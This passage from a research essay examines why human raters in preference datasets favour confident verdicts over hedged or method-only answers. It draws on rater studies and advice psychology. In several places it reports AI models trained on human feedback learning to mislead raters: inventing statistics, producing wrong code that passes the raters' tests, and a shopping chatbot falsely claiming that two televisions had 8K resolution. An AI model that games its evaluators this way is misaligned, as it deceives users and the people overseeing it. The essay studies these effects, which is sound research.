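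The features are also based only on the answers, because embedding the prompts too did not consistently improve the researchers' predictions. An answer that hedges about a holiday and one that hedges about an unsolved scientific question can therefore show the same feature, and the win-rate change averages over both. If everyday prompts are far more common, they largely determine that average.

Another result from Community Alignment shows how misleading such an average can be. Answers did 34 points worse when they emphasised environmental sustainability, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the prompts had nothing to do with the environment. One beginner asked for help building a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of being online. The raters were probably objecting to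 irrelevant advice.

A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability in general, even when the user asks about the environment. Movva and colleagues worry that a model trained on HH-RLHF may similarly learn to avoid any uncertainty. Training could then penalise honest uncertainty about open problems, even if raters had judged every pair correctly. It might also penalise answers that offer a method, if the reward model treats them as a form of uncertainty.

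The Arena refusals show that reward models learn such patterns. A reward model trained on the original votes got 8.9% of items right on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its score rose to 46.2%, and its other abilities did not get worse. Developers could correct a bias against plans in the same way, but only with pairs that compare a plan with another kind of answer.

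All the win-rate changes are correlations. Raters may dislike something that often accompanies an unpopular feature, such as a preachy tone, rather than the feature itself. This distinction matters for understanding raters, but less for predicting what training will do, because a reward model can learn a correlation whatever its cause.

The features also leave much of the raters' behaviour unexplained. Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model that could use the full text. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the reward model averaged 0.766 and the features 0.672. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, the dataset that produced the −14 for uncertainty. Raters there might have consistently favoured or penalized plans in a way that none of the dataset's 24 features captures.

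There is some evidence that the features reflect people's actual reasons. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

Other choices may not express a settled preference. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters who compare answers with different strengths tend to judge by whichever quality stands out, and a forced choice hides their uncertainty. A verdict and a method answer have different strengths, so a rater might well pick the verdict because its conclusion is easy to spot. The paper recommends adding an "unsure" option, which would show how often raters find the choice difficult.

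### What experts choose between

Researchers are more likely than casual users to ask about open problems, and they are better able to judge a plan. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, put questions to pairs of models and cast 20,832 votes on the answers. When a second expert judged a sample of the same pairs, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. About 23% of the questions concern a field's challenges and limitations, and 9% are about methods, such as how to combine renewable energy sources into a stable supply. Many of these questions presumably have no settled answer.

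Yet the pairs are unlikely to contain many method answers. Both models receive the same passages from scientific papers and an instruction to write an answer with citations, so the experts choose between two summaries of existing research. Zhao and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which both answers were poor or a leading model lost. Failing to answer the question and lacking detail were among the five most common faults. Experts, like other raters, seem to dislike answers that avoid the question.

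These expert raters also seem to pay closer attention to substance. Length affected their votes less than it affected votes in Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They preferred citations that supported the claims and marked down irrelevant ones, whereas users of a similar site for web search rewarded both kinds. An expert rater may therefore be better at telling a sound trial design from a padded one.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. After controlling for which models wrote the answers, they found that experts slightly preferred more varied sources but fewer citations overall, and that answer length had no significant effect.

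Hou and colleagues also print a pair of answers that comes close to contrasting a hedge with a verdict. A researcher had asked how a model's size affects its performance across languages when it can look up documents. One answer called this a subject of ongoing study and said the benefit of larger models is not always clear-cut. The other said larger models generally do better, with diminishing returns. Hou and colleagues do not say which answer won, and they did not measure directness. But SciArena's votes are public, so someone could use Movva and colleagues' method to estimate how non-committal answers fare with scientists.

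In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 779 people submitted their own tasks and data, then compared two complete analyses by AI agents for each task without knowing which model had written which. Across 2,038 votes, the reason they gave most often was that the winning analysis was more complete. Analyses that took longer to run won more often, as did those with more figures and tables, even after the researchers controlled for which models were competing. An answer that offers only a method leaves out the result, so people who value completeness might mark it down, while an answer with both a method and a verdict would give them more than a verdict alone. In this setting, though, a plan on its own would usually deserve to lose, because an agent that has the data can carry out the analysis.

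The users could explain their votes by choosing from seven reasons, including accuracy, better charts and speed. None of the seven was about admitting that the data could not answer the question. A user who valued this would have had to choose "Other" and write it in.

Of two more datasets, one compares research plans and the other compares research findings. For *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), graduate students with reviewing experience compared 120 pairs of research proposals and said which one in each pair they would advance to a serious project. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of full reports on the same query and chose the one that better met the need behind it. Neither dataset pairs a plan with a verdict, so neither can show which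 of the two raters prefer.

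## How confident wording and hard-to-check claims sway raters

Uncertain answers tend to lose votes in preference datasets, but the votes can't show whether raters object to the doubtful wording or to something that comes with it. Experimenters can find out by changing the wording. Their results are easiest to understand given the rater's situation. Someone comparing a verdict with a method usually has a few minutes and no answer key, sees a single reply from each model, and can't try out the method. Each of these conditions could favour the verdict.

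### The conditions of a single rating

Raters often decide before they finish reading. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Raters skipped more words toward the end of an answer. On average, they skipped 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, although the rejected answers were slightly shorter. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in only 25%, so an answer that makes a poor first impression is less likely to be revisited.

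Stopping partway through an answer does little harm to a verdict that opens with "Yes". The tutor trial design ends with the score thresholds that decide the question, so a rater who stops halfway reads about recruiting schools but not about how the results would answer the question. Nobody appears to have tested whether plans lose votes for this reason, but an experimenter could do so by moving the thresholds to the first line.

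Time pressure also affects careful raters. People who rated text for *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) got faster as the session went on. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asks its legal experts to try not to spend more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, though some documents are over 100 pages long. It also asks them to pick a winner "even if it feels like a coin toss". When ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they chose the same side only 68% of the time. This inconsistency suggests that many choices are close enough for tone or a first impression to tip them, though it doesn't in itself favour verdicts.

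Raters have no answer key for either kind of answer. They can't check whether daily tutoring weakens unaided work, or whether a trial in 120 schools would show whether it does, so they have to go by how convincing each answer sounds. The experiments closest to this situation use questions with known answers but give raters too little time or incentive to find them.

Raters who see only one turn cannot see how a reply helps later in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues suspected that raters undervalue clarifying questions for this reason, but their experiments used simulated users, so the suspicion remains untested on human raters.

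Finally, raters never learn how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, one who bought a product without the feature they needed scored −1, and one who bought a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on the price. During training, satisfaction rose while the average score fell below zero, so the customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one case the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated raters saw what the customer had ended up with before giving their ratings, satisfaction and the average score rose together. Chatbots trained on these later ratings also did better in an online study with real people.

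This is good evidence that people can reward false reassurance when they rate too early. It is weaker evidence about how they rate plans, because the chatbot's task was to recommend a product and none of its replies proposed a way to find something out.

### Assertive answers and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on tone in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Using hidden instructions, they asked for one set of answers to be authoritative and persuasive, as if the model knew the topic very well, and another to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain". They asked for simple language in a third set and complex language in a fourth, and gave no special instruction for a fifth.

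One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, a second marked particular kinds of error, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request.

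| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The rate at which crowdworkers marked errors was 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers but only 9% of the researchers' rate for assertive ones. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of accuracy.

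The crowdworkers were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60p for each pair, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. So raters may skip checking even when a question has a known answer they could look up.

The researchers' own figures are rough. If they divided the 300 answers evenly among the five styles, each rate comes from about 60 answers, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven answers. They also knew what they were testing for, and they say their annotations were not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance.

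In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that the same model had written to a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression led raters to see other faults. A rater who expects a yes or no might likewise find extra faults in an answer that proposes a trial design.

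Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. One explanation is that refusals are easier to spot than false statements. If so, answers that offer a method are at a disadvantage on open problems, because a rater can see at once that the conclusion is missing but can't tell when a stated conclusion is wrong.

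Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and the cautious answers scored lowest. But the instruction to be cautious changed the tone and also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Some other answers also left out what the user wanted. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that, described how to make ordinary gin and suggested a recipe website. A rater may give this answer a low score because the recipe is missing rather than because the tone is cautious.

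The study also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when raters judged their quality to be equal. Command learned from preference scores by a different procedure. But the models also came from different companies and had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

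### Words of doubt

Raters who prefer assertive answers could be rewarding certainty or penalizing doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain statements to those with either kind of marker.

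Raters in these datasets penalized doubt slightly and did not reward explicit claims of certainty. An answer that offers a method therefore doesn't need to call its proposed trial definitely the best, only to avoid hedges such as "perhaps".

A second experiment suggests that readers take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI agent's reply. People relied on the agent about 90% of the time when it began with either a strengthener or a plain phrase like "The answer is". When it began with a weakener, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. By this standard, "Randomly choose half of 120 schools" sounds confident.

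Doubtful wording can help people who see the results. In another version of the game, the agent's wording matched its accuracy, and players learned after each question whether they had been right to rely on it. After about 20 rounds, they relied on nearly all the confident replies and almost none of the doubtful ones. When five of the first 20 rounds contained confident mistakes, players did worse even after the agent became reliable, averaging 86% in the later rounds. Raters of open problems get no such feedback, so they can't learn which model's confidence to trust.

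Stated confidence also affects people who are trying to get the answer right. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants. Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy from 63% to 69% and their confidence from 67% to 78%. In a group that also saw how confident the model was, accuracy rose about as much, from 62% to 70%, but confidence rose more, from 69% to 85%. A confident verdict may likewise make raters surer of it without making them better at judging it.

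Training may enlarge the penalty for doubt. Zhou and colleagues had an open reward model trained on the four datasets score replies to the capital-city questions that consisted only of opening phrases. Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened openings means the plain one would almost always win, whereas the raters preferred it only slightly. The gap might be smaller for complete answers, which would give the reward model more text to score.

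### Persuading raters who are short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model to please raters who cannot check everything. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and had people judge outputs from before and after the training.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). 35 experienced readers had three minutes for each question, too little time to read a whole passage. Ten students had ten minutes to test each program. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that the readers and students accepted as correct.

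| Task | Source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Model trained on judgments of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | Model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the answers became hardly any more correct. Wrong answers had become harder to spot because the trained model supported them with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including statistics that one reader cited as a reason for agreeing. Many of the wrong programs passed all the tests that the students thought to write. The raters had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

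Part of this evidence is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the passages. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore do little to make the model more accurate, and the reward model could not detect any improvement.

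Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. The model learned to answer correctly more often, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and its finding that people with three minutes accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers still stands. The rerun casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such a model.

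Missing passages are a serious flaw in a reading comprehension experiment, but on an open problem, the deciding evidence is missing even when the code is correct. Neither the model nor the grader has the exam results that would settle the tutor question, so training can reward a verdict only for how convincing it is. The original finding is therefore more relevant to open problems than to ordinary questions, but it may be fragile. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Also, Wen and colleagues' model had to choose between two answers about each passage, so it could not have learned to propose a method.

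### Do experts check more?

Citations can help show whether expert raters check an answer's claims, since a citation makes a claim seem supported but takes time to verify. Users of the public web-search site rewarded irrelevant citations, and according to *Search Arena* (2025), citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on their votes.

Researchers seem less easily impressed by citations. The SciArena experts slightly preferred answers with fewer citations, and Hou and colleagues found the same tendency in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a second dataset with PhD-level raters. Those raters also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Raters in both datasets could consult the sources.

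The evidence from scientific questions is mixed. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that voters on a different platform consistently preferred literature reviews with more citations, even when the reviews barely discussed the cited work. None of these studies varied how confidently the answers were worded, so we don't yet know whether experts are less swayed by tone. Expertise should help a rater notice a flawed trial design or a misused source, but even an expert can't know which verdict on an open problem is right.

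### Separating tone from form

A method answer can sound as confident as any verdict. If raters dislike only doubtful wording, a developer can protect plans by having models write them firmly. If raters dislike answers without a conclusion, firmer wording won't be enough. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs four answers to the tutor question:

| | Confident tone | Doubtful tone |
|---|---|---|
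| **Verdict** | Yes. Daily use of an AI tutor weakens pupils' ability to work alone, because the tutor does their thinking. Schools should limit it to occasional use. | Daily use of an AI tutor may weaken pupils' ability to work alone, perhaps because the tutor does some of their thinking. Schools might want to limit it to occasional use. |
| **Method** | Randomly choose half of 120 schools to use the tutor daily for two years, then examine all pupils without AI. If the tutor schools score clearly lower, the answer is yes. If they clearly don't, it is no. | It might be worth randomly choosing half of 120 schools to use the tutor daily for two years, then perhaps examining all pupils without AI. If the tutor schools score clearly lower, the answer may be yes. If they clearly don't, it may be no. |

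The most revealing comparison is between a confidently worded method and a hesitantly worded verdict, because raters who care only about tone will choose the method and those who care only about getting a conclusion will choose the verdict. If raters prefer a confident verdict to a hesitant method, either motive could explain their choice.

Suppose a confident tone adds 0.5 to an answer's reward and a verdict adds 0.3. A confidently worded verdict would lead a tentatively worded method by 0.8 and win 69% of the time. An experimenter who compared only these two might report a strong bias against methods, although tone accounts for most of the gap. If both answers were worded confidently, the verdict would win only 57% of the time. If only the method were worded confidently, it would beat the verdict 55% of the time.

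The effects of tone and answer type may not simply add together. In the verdict, "may" means the conclusion could be wrong, while "it might be worth" in the method leaves the trial design unchanged. Raters might therefore mind hedging more in one type of answer than in the other. With all four answers, an experimenter can measure the effect of tone separately for verdicts and for methods.

Hosking and colleagues found that telling a model to sound cautious also made it refuse more often, which suggests editing the answers by hand instead. A separate group should then confirm that the two confident answers sound equally confident.

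None of the experiments on tone described here included method answers. Raters might penalize a plan for being tentative, but they might also give a firmly worded plan more credit than it deserves. Few raters could work out whether 120 schools are enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, but the exact numbers may still impress them, as the invented statistics impressed Wen and colleagues' reader.

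An experimenter could test for this with a plan that has a self-selection problem because schools choose whether to use the tutor. If raters prefer this plan when it sounds confident to the randomised trial when it sounds doubtful, then tone can hide mistakes in a method, just as it hid factual errors from the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study.

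## How people judge advisers who do not give a recommendation

Human advisers often don't say what they would choose. A doctor may describe two treatments and leave the choice to the patient, or a friend may suggest a way to compare two job offers without naming the better one. Psychologists have measured how people rate such advisers. Their experiments come closer to comparing a method with a verdict than the experiments on wording do.

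Few studies look at advisers who don't give a recommendation, because psychologists have usually defined advice as a recommendation. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, they most often measure how far people follow the advice. That measure doesn't suit a research plan, which names no option to follow.

### Four kinds of advice

*What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?* (Dalal and Bonaccio, 2010) used a wider definition. It compared four kinds of advice, along with sympathy, which people often offer with advice. The examples here concern someone with two job offers, and most follow *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014), a thesis that Bonaccio supervised.

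| Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation for an option | Take offer A. |
| Recommendation against an option | Don't take offer B. |
| Information about the options | A has better benefits, but B gives you more chance of promotion. |
| Advice on how to decide | Give each job points for pay, location and prospects, then add them up. |
| Sympathy | This is a big decision, and I'll support you whatever you choose. |

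Advice on how to decide is the most similar to a method answer, because both describe a procedure and leave the conclusion to the person who follows it. The main difference is that the job seeker can add up the points right away because the facts are already available, whereas the tutor trial is meant to produce facts that nobody has yet.

Dalal and Bonaccio used a technique called policy-capturing. Each participant rates many short scenarios, and the researchers vary which features each scenario contains. A regression then works out from the ratings how much each feature matters. In simplified form, it looks like this:

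satisfaction = b₀ + b₁F + b₂N + b₃I + b₄H + b₅S

F, N, I, H and S stand for the five kinds of help in the order of the table. Each is 1 if the adviser gave that kind of help and 0 if not, so b₄ is how much advice on how to decide adds to a person's satisfaction when the other help stays the same. Participants don't have to explain or even know what they value, because the technique can reveal what *Policy-Capturing* (2017) calls people's "implicit" models of a problem. Movva and colleagues ran a similar regression on preference data, but they had to use existing answers. Here the researchers decide which features appear together, so they can separate the effect of one from the effects of the others.

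*How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) describes two studies of how students judge advice. In the first, hundreds of students imagined getting advice from a friend about decisions such as which job to apply for. They responded positively to every kind of help but consistently preferred information about the options. In the second, other students imagined asking an expert where to open a shop, how to lay off staff or how to invest an inheritance. They also liked information best, but this time they particularly welcomed a recommendation for one option, most of all when investing the inheritance.

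People therefore liked advice on how to decide, though not as much as information. The expert may be why recommendations were more popular in the second study, but that study also had different students and decisions, either of which could be the reason.

Dalal and Bonaccio interpret the ratings as showing that people want advice to help them decide correctly and to leave them in charge of the decision. Information does both. A points system also leaves them in charge, but it can't help them decide correctly if they don't know enough about the options to award the points.

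A head teacher who asks about AI tutors would presumably like information best too. Nobody has the long-term exam results, but other evidence is relevant, such as the Tennessee trial. The sample method answer includes none of it. If people value information as much as these students did, a model could probably make its plans more popular by starting with what researchers have found.

Some people also prefer information to guidance when the guidance comes from an AI system. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) reports that people preparing for a negotiation preferred a complete handbook, which they could read in any order and at their own pace, to an AI coach that led them through the material. One participant compared the handbook to a printed map and the coach to Google Maps. But a negotiation handbook contains answers as well as methods, so this preference doesn't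 show that people would accept a method alone.

### Advisers who leave the choice open

*Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) found that people judge advisers less favorably when they make no recommendation. It reports six experiments with 3,867 people in total. In each experiment, all the advisers described the options, then some recommended one while others told advisees to choose according to their own preferences. Kassirer and colleagues describe advisers who made no recommendation as giving advice on "the decision process but not the ultimate decision".

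In the first experiment, 196 people in Chicago's parks imagined choosing between two medical procedures. The doctor explained that the procedures had different risks and that either could turn out well. Half the participants then read that the choice was theirs, and the other half read that the doctor recommended one of the procedures, which the researchers had picked at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the doctor who left the choice to them as less helpful (4.04 versus 4.58) and less competent (4.68 versus 5.08) than the doctor who recommended a procedure. They were also less likely to say they would return to the doctor who made no recommendation, although they considered the two equally ethical.

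The second experiment added decisions about which retirement plan to choose and how to approach an important work presentation. For the presentation, the adviser was a senior colleague.

| Scenario | Helpfulness, choice left open | Helpfulness, recommendation | Competence, choice left open | Competence, recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 4.36 | 5.43 | 5.18 | 5.52 |
| Financial | 3.87 | 5.04 | 4.82 | 5.38 |
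| Workplace | 4.54 | 5.35 | 5.78 | 5.76 |

Advisers who left the choice open were rated about a point lower for helpfulness. Their competence ratings fell much less, and the senior colleague's did not fall at all. Further analysis suggested that people were less willing to return to these advisers mainly because they found them unhelpful. Developers therefore probably can't protect method answers by having models write them more firmly, because firm wording may make an adviser seem more competent but does not supply the missing recommendation.

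The third experiment most closely resembles how raters label preference pairs. Its 802 participants read what one or two doctors had told a friend who faced a similar decision. Some participants read about a single doctor and said whether they would want that doctor for their own illness. Of those who read about a doctor who left the choice open, 78% said yes, compared with 89% of those who read about one who recommended a procedure. The others read about both doctors and had to pick one, and 67.5% picked the one who recommended a procedure.

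That majority corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.675/0.325), or about 0.73, under the Bradley-Terry formula. A doctor whom nearly four in five people would accept still loses about two in three comparisons, and preference pairs don't record that most people found the doctor acceptable. If raters judge method answers the same way, a reward model will learn to score them well below verdicts even though most raters find them good enough.

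These participants may not have been mistaken. In real life, a doctor's recommendation usually reflects knowledge that the patient lacks. It can also make a hard choice less stressful, and participants in the second experiment felt more confident and comfortable about deciding when they got one. But in the first experiment, neither procedure was better and the researchers picked the recommendation at random, so it contained no information about which to choose. Participants still gave the doctor credit for it. In a later experiment, more than 90% of the people who got a recommendation followed it. People could likewise give an adviser credit for a verdict on an open problem, and follow it, even when it is no better than a guess.

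Many doctors did not foresee these reactions. Kassirer and colleagues asked 127 physicians how patients would respond, and 49% expected to seem more helpful if they left the choice open. Of 38 financial advisers, 89% correctly expected clients to find a recommendation more helpful.

### Adding a method or withholding a recommendation

The two papers can both be right about whether people like advice on how to decide, because they measured different things. Dalal and Bonaccio estimated how much each kind of advice adds to a reply. Kassirer and colleagues measured how much a reply loses when it has no recommendation. For example, if information added 1 point to a person's satisfaction, a recommendation added 0.6, and advice on how to decide added 0.4, people would like all three, as Dalal and Bonaccio found. But replacing the recommendation with advice on how to decide would still lower satisfaction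 by 0.2 points.

The fifth experiment is the most informative about this kind of replacement. Its 806 participants faced a medical or financial decision. For half of them, the adviser also described similar cases and what those earlier patients or clients had chosen. The table shows the average helpfulness scores.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra guidance** | 4.31 | 5.07 |
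| **Extra guidance** | 5.25 | 5.63 |

Extra guidance halved the penalty for leaving the choice open, from 0.76 to 0.38. An adviser who gave guidance without a recommendation scored slightly higher than one who gave a recommendation without guidance, at 5.25 against 5.07. People also rated that adviser as slightly more competent and were slightly more willing to return. If each group had about 200 people, these differences could be due to chance, but the results still make it unlikely that people find thorough guidance much less helpful than a bare recommendation.

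This suggests that people who don't get a conclusion will give a lot of credit for other help, which is encouraging for method answers. The adviser who offered both a conclusion and other help scored highest, which supports the combined answer. However, the guidance was mostly information about other people's experiences, which people like anyway, and, unlike a trial design, it let the advisee decide straight away.

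People rate an adviser as less helpful for leaving the choice open, even when nobody has asked for a recommendation. In the fourth experiment, with 807 participants, only some of the imaginary patients asked the doctor what they should do. Participants rated the doctor 0.86 points less helpful for leaving the choice open when the patient had asked, and 0.61 points less helpful when the patient had not. Both penalties were large, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Anyone who puts a question to a chatbot has made a direct request, like the patients who asked.

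### Hard decisions and expert knowledge

In their first five experiments, Kassirer and colleagues told participants that they faced a difficult decision and felt unsure. In the sixth, they gave 805 people a real choice between two raffles and asked how hard they found it. One raffle offered smaller prizes immediately and the other a larger prize after two weeks, but both were worth about $3 on average. A supposed expert, who had watched earlier draws, said it was impossible to tell which was objectively better. The expert then told half the participants to choose whichever they were more comfortable with. The other half heard much the same, plus a recommendation that the researchers had again chosen at random. Participants could pay the expert up to 10 cents.

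On average, the two kinds of expert earned about the same, but the payments depended on how difficult people found the choice. If d is a person's difficulty score from 1 to 7, the paper's regression predicts this difference in cents between the pay of an expert who recommended a raffle and one who didn't:

2 × [−0.063 + 0.152 × (d − 3.45)]

People who found the choice as hard as possible would pay about 0.95 cents more for a recommendation, while those who found it very easy would pay about 0.87 cents less. The difference disappears at a difficulty score of about 3.9. Ratings of competence followed a similar pattern. The harder people found the choice, the less they valued an expert who left it to them, but their opinion of the expert who recommended a raffle barely changed.

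Difficulty may therefore explain part of the contrast with Dalal and Bonaccio's results, if their students did not find the imaginary decisions especially hard. The effect of difficulty also suggests that people with an open problem will want a recommendation more than most, because the evidence doesn't settle their question. People who already have a strong opinion might be happier without a recommendation, since those with strong preferences in the raffle experiment found the decision easier.

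Someone who compares two answers about AI tutors does not have to decide whether a school should use them, so an answer that leaves the decision open does not burden the rater. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* similarly distinguishes bystanders who evaluate advice from people who have a decision to make. If people want recommendations mainly to escape a hard choice, raters should penalize answers that offer a method instead of a verdict less than the people asking for advice do. If people take a missing recommendation as a sign of incompetence, raters may penalize such answers just as much. Kassirer and colleagues' third experiment can't settle this, because participants judged advice that doctors had given to someone else but were choosing a doctor for themselves.

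Kassirer and colleagues also think the penalty arises when the adviser knows much more than the advisee. The workplace scenario fits this idea because the senior colleague seemed just as competent without making a recommendation. But the colleague was still rated 0.81 points less helpful, and the differences between the three scenarios were not statistically significant.

*Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making* reports interviews in which people with Parkinson's disease said they often let their doctor decide on matters that need technical knowledge, such as the dose of a drug, but wanted more say over treatments that could severely affect their quality of life. Fierce Healthcare's *Shared decision-making* describes a survey of 8,308 hospital patients in Chicago, in which 97% wanted doctors to offer them choices and consider their opinions,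 but 67% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. They wanted the most guidance when there was no obvious best option.

Whether AI tutors weaken pupils' unaided work is a technical question that the head teacher's preferences can't settle. The head teacher might therefore expect an expert to answer it, and might be more annoyed by a missing conclusion than a patient who has to weigh one side effect against another. But a method answer describes evidence that could settle the question, while a doctor who says "it's up to you" leaves the patient to decide from their own preferences.

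Recommending an action is also different from answering a question. The doctors who made recommendations said only what they would do, not that one procedure was better than the other. The raffle expert did the same, and said outright that nobody could know the answer. A chatbot could follow their example by setting out the tutor trial and adding "Until the results are in, keep the tutor to occasional use", which doesn't say whether daily use does harm. Adding this advice to a method answer might avoid much of the penalty that Kassirer and colleagues found, without requiring the model to guess at the truth. The advice would still need a justification, such as that a school can increase use later more easily than it can undo two years of poor learning.

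### When the adviser is an AI

People may expect different things from a chatbot than from a doctor. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked people about four ways to design an adviser for decisions about health and finance. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their freedom to choose. They preferred a human expert to give information with a recommendation, but an AI to give information alone.

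If raters feel the same way, a chatbot that doesn't give a recommendation might not be penalized as doctors are. But information about the options is different from a research plan, and the participants were describing what they wanted in hypothetical situations. Wiesenfeld and Nov, quoted in the blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, point out that many people continue to use AI systems that make decisions for them. Arena's visitors knew they were comparing AI models and still tended to vote against cautious, non-committal answers.

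The preference could also depend on the chatbot's design. In research cited in the same passage, people were much more likely to follow advice from a human than from an AI, but the difference almost vanished when the AI seemed human. Today's chatbots call themselves "I" and reply conversationally, so users may come to expect recommendations from them as they do from people.

People who use an automated adviser seem to appreciate recommendations. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* describes an experiment in which people had to select the right uncrewed vehicle for a task. With a recommendation, they chose more accurately, reached correct decisions faster and rated the system as more usable, though they did not trust it more. The higher rating seems fair because each task, unlike an open problem, had a known right answer, and the recommendation helped people find it.

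In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people made investment decisions with two AI assistants. One recommended investments, while the other commented on and extended the person's own reasoning. People made slightly better decisions with the second assistant, but the first took less mental effort to use. A rater who dislikes effort could therefore prefer a recommendation even when the other kind of help leads to better decisions.

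### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Kassirer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the lower competence scores. An adviser who makes no recommendation may seem not to know the answer, or may seem to know it but be unwilling to tell. Research on confidence helps explain when admitting uncertainty makes people think less of an adviser.

The confidence heuristic, which Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seemed to follow, was named in research on human forecasters. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities that matched how often the stocks rose, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser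 was more knowledgeable.

That preference is partly reasonable. Someone who knows a lot about a stock can justifiably give a probability close to 0% or 100%, while someone who knows nothing should stay near 50%. Extreme probabilities are therefore a sign of knowledge among honest forecasters. But an adviser can also give them without knowing anything, and people who don't check the adviser's record can't tell whether the confidence is justified.

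*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* lists confidence, expertise, past accuracy and access to relevant information among the things people consider when they weigh advice. A rater comparing two anonymous answers to an open problem knows almost nothing about the last three, so confidence may influence the rater more than it would influence a patient listening to a familiar doctor.

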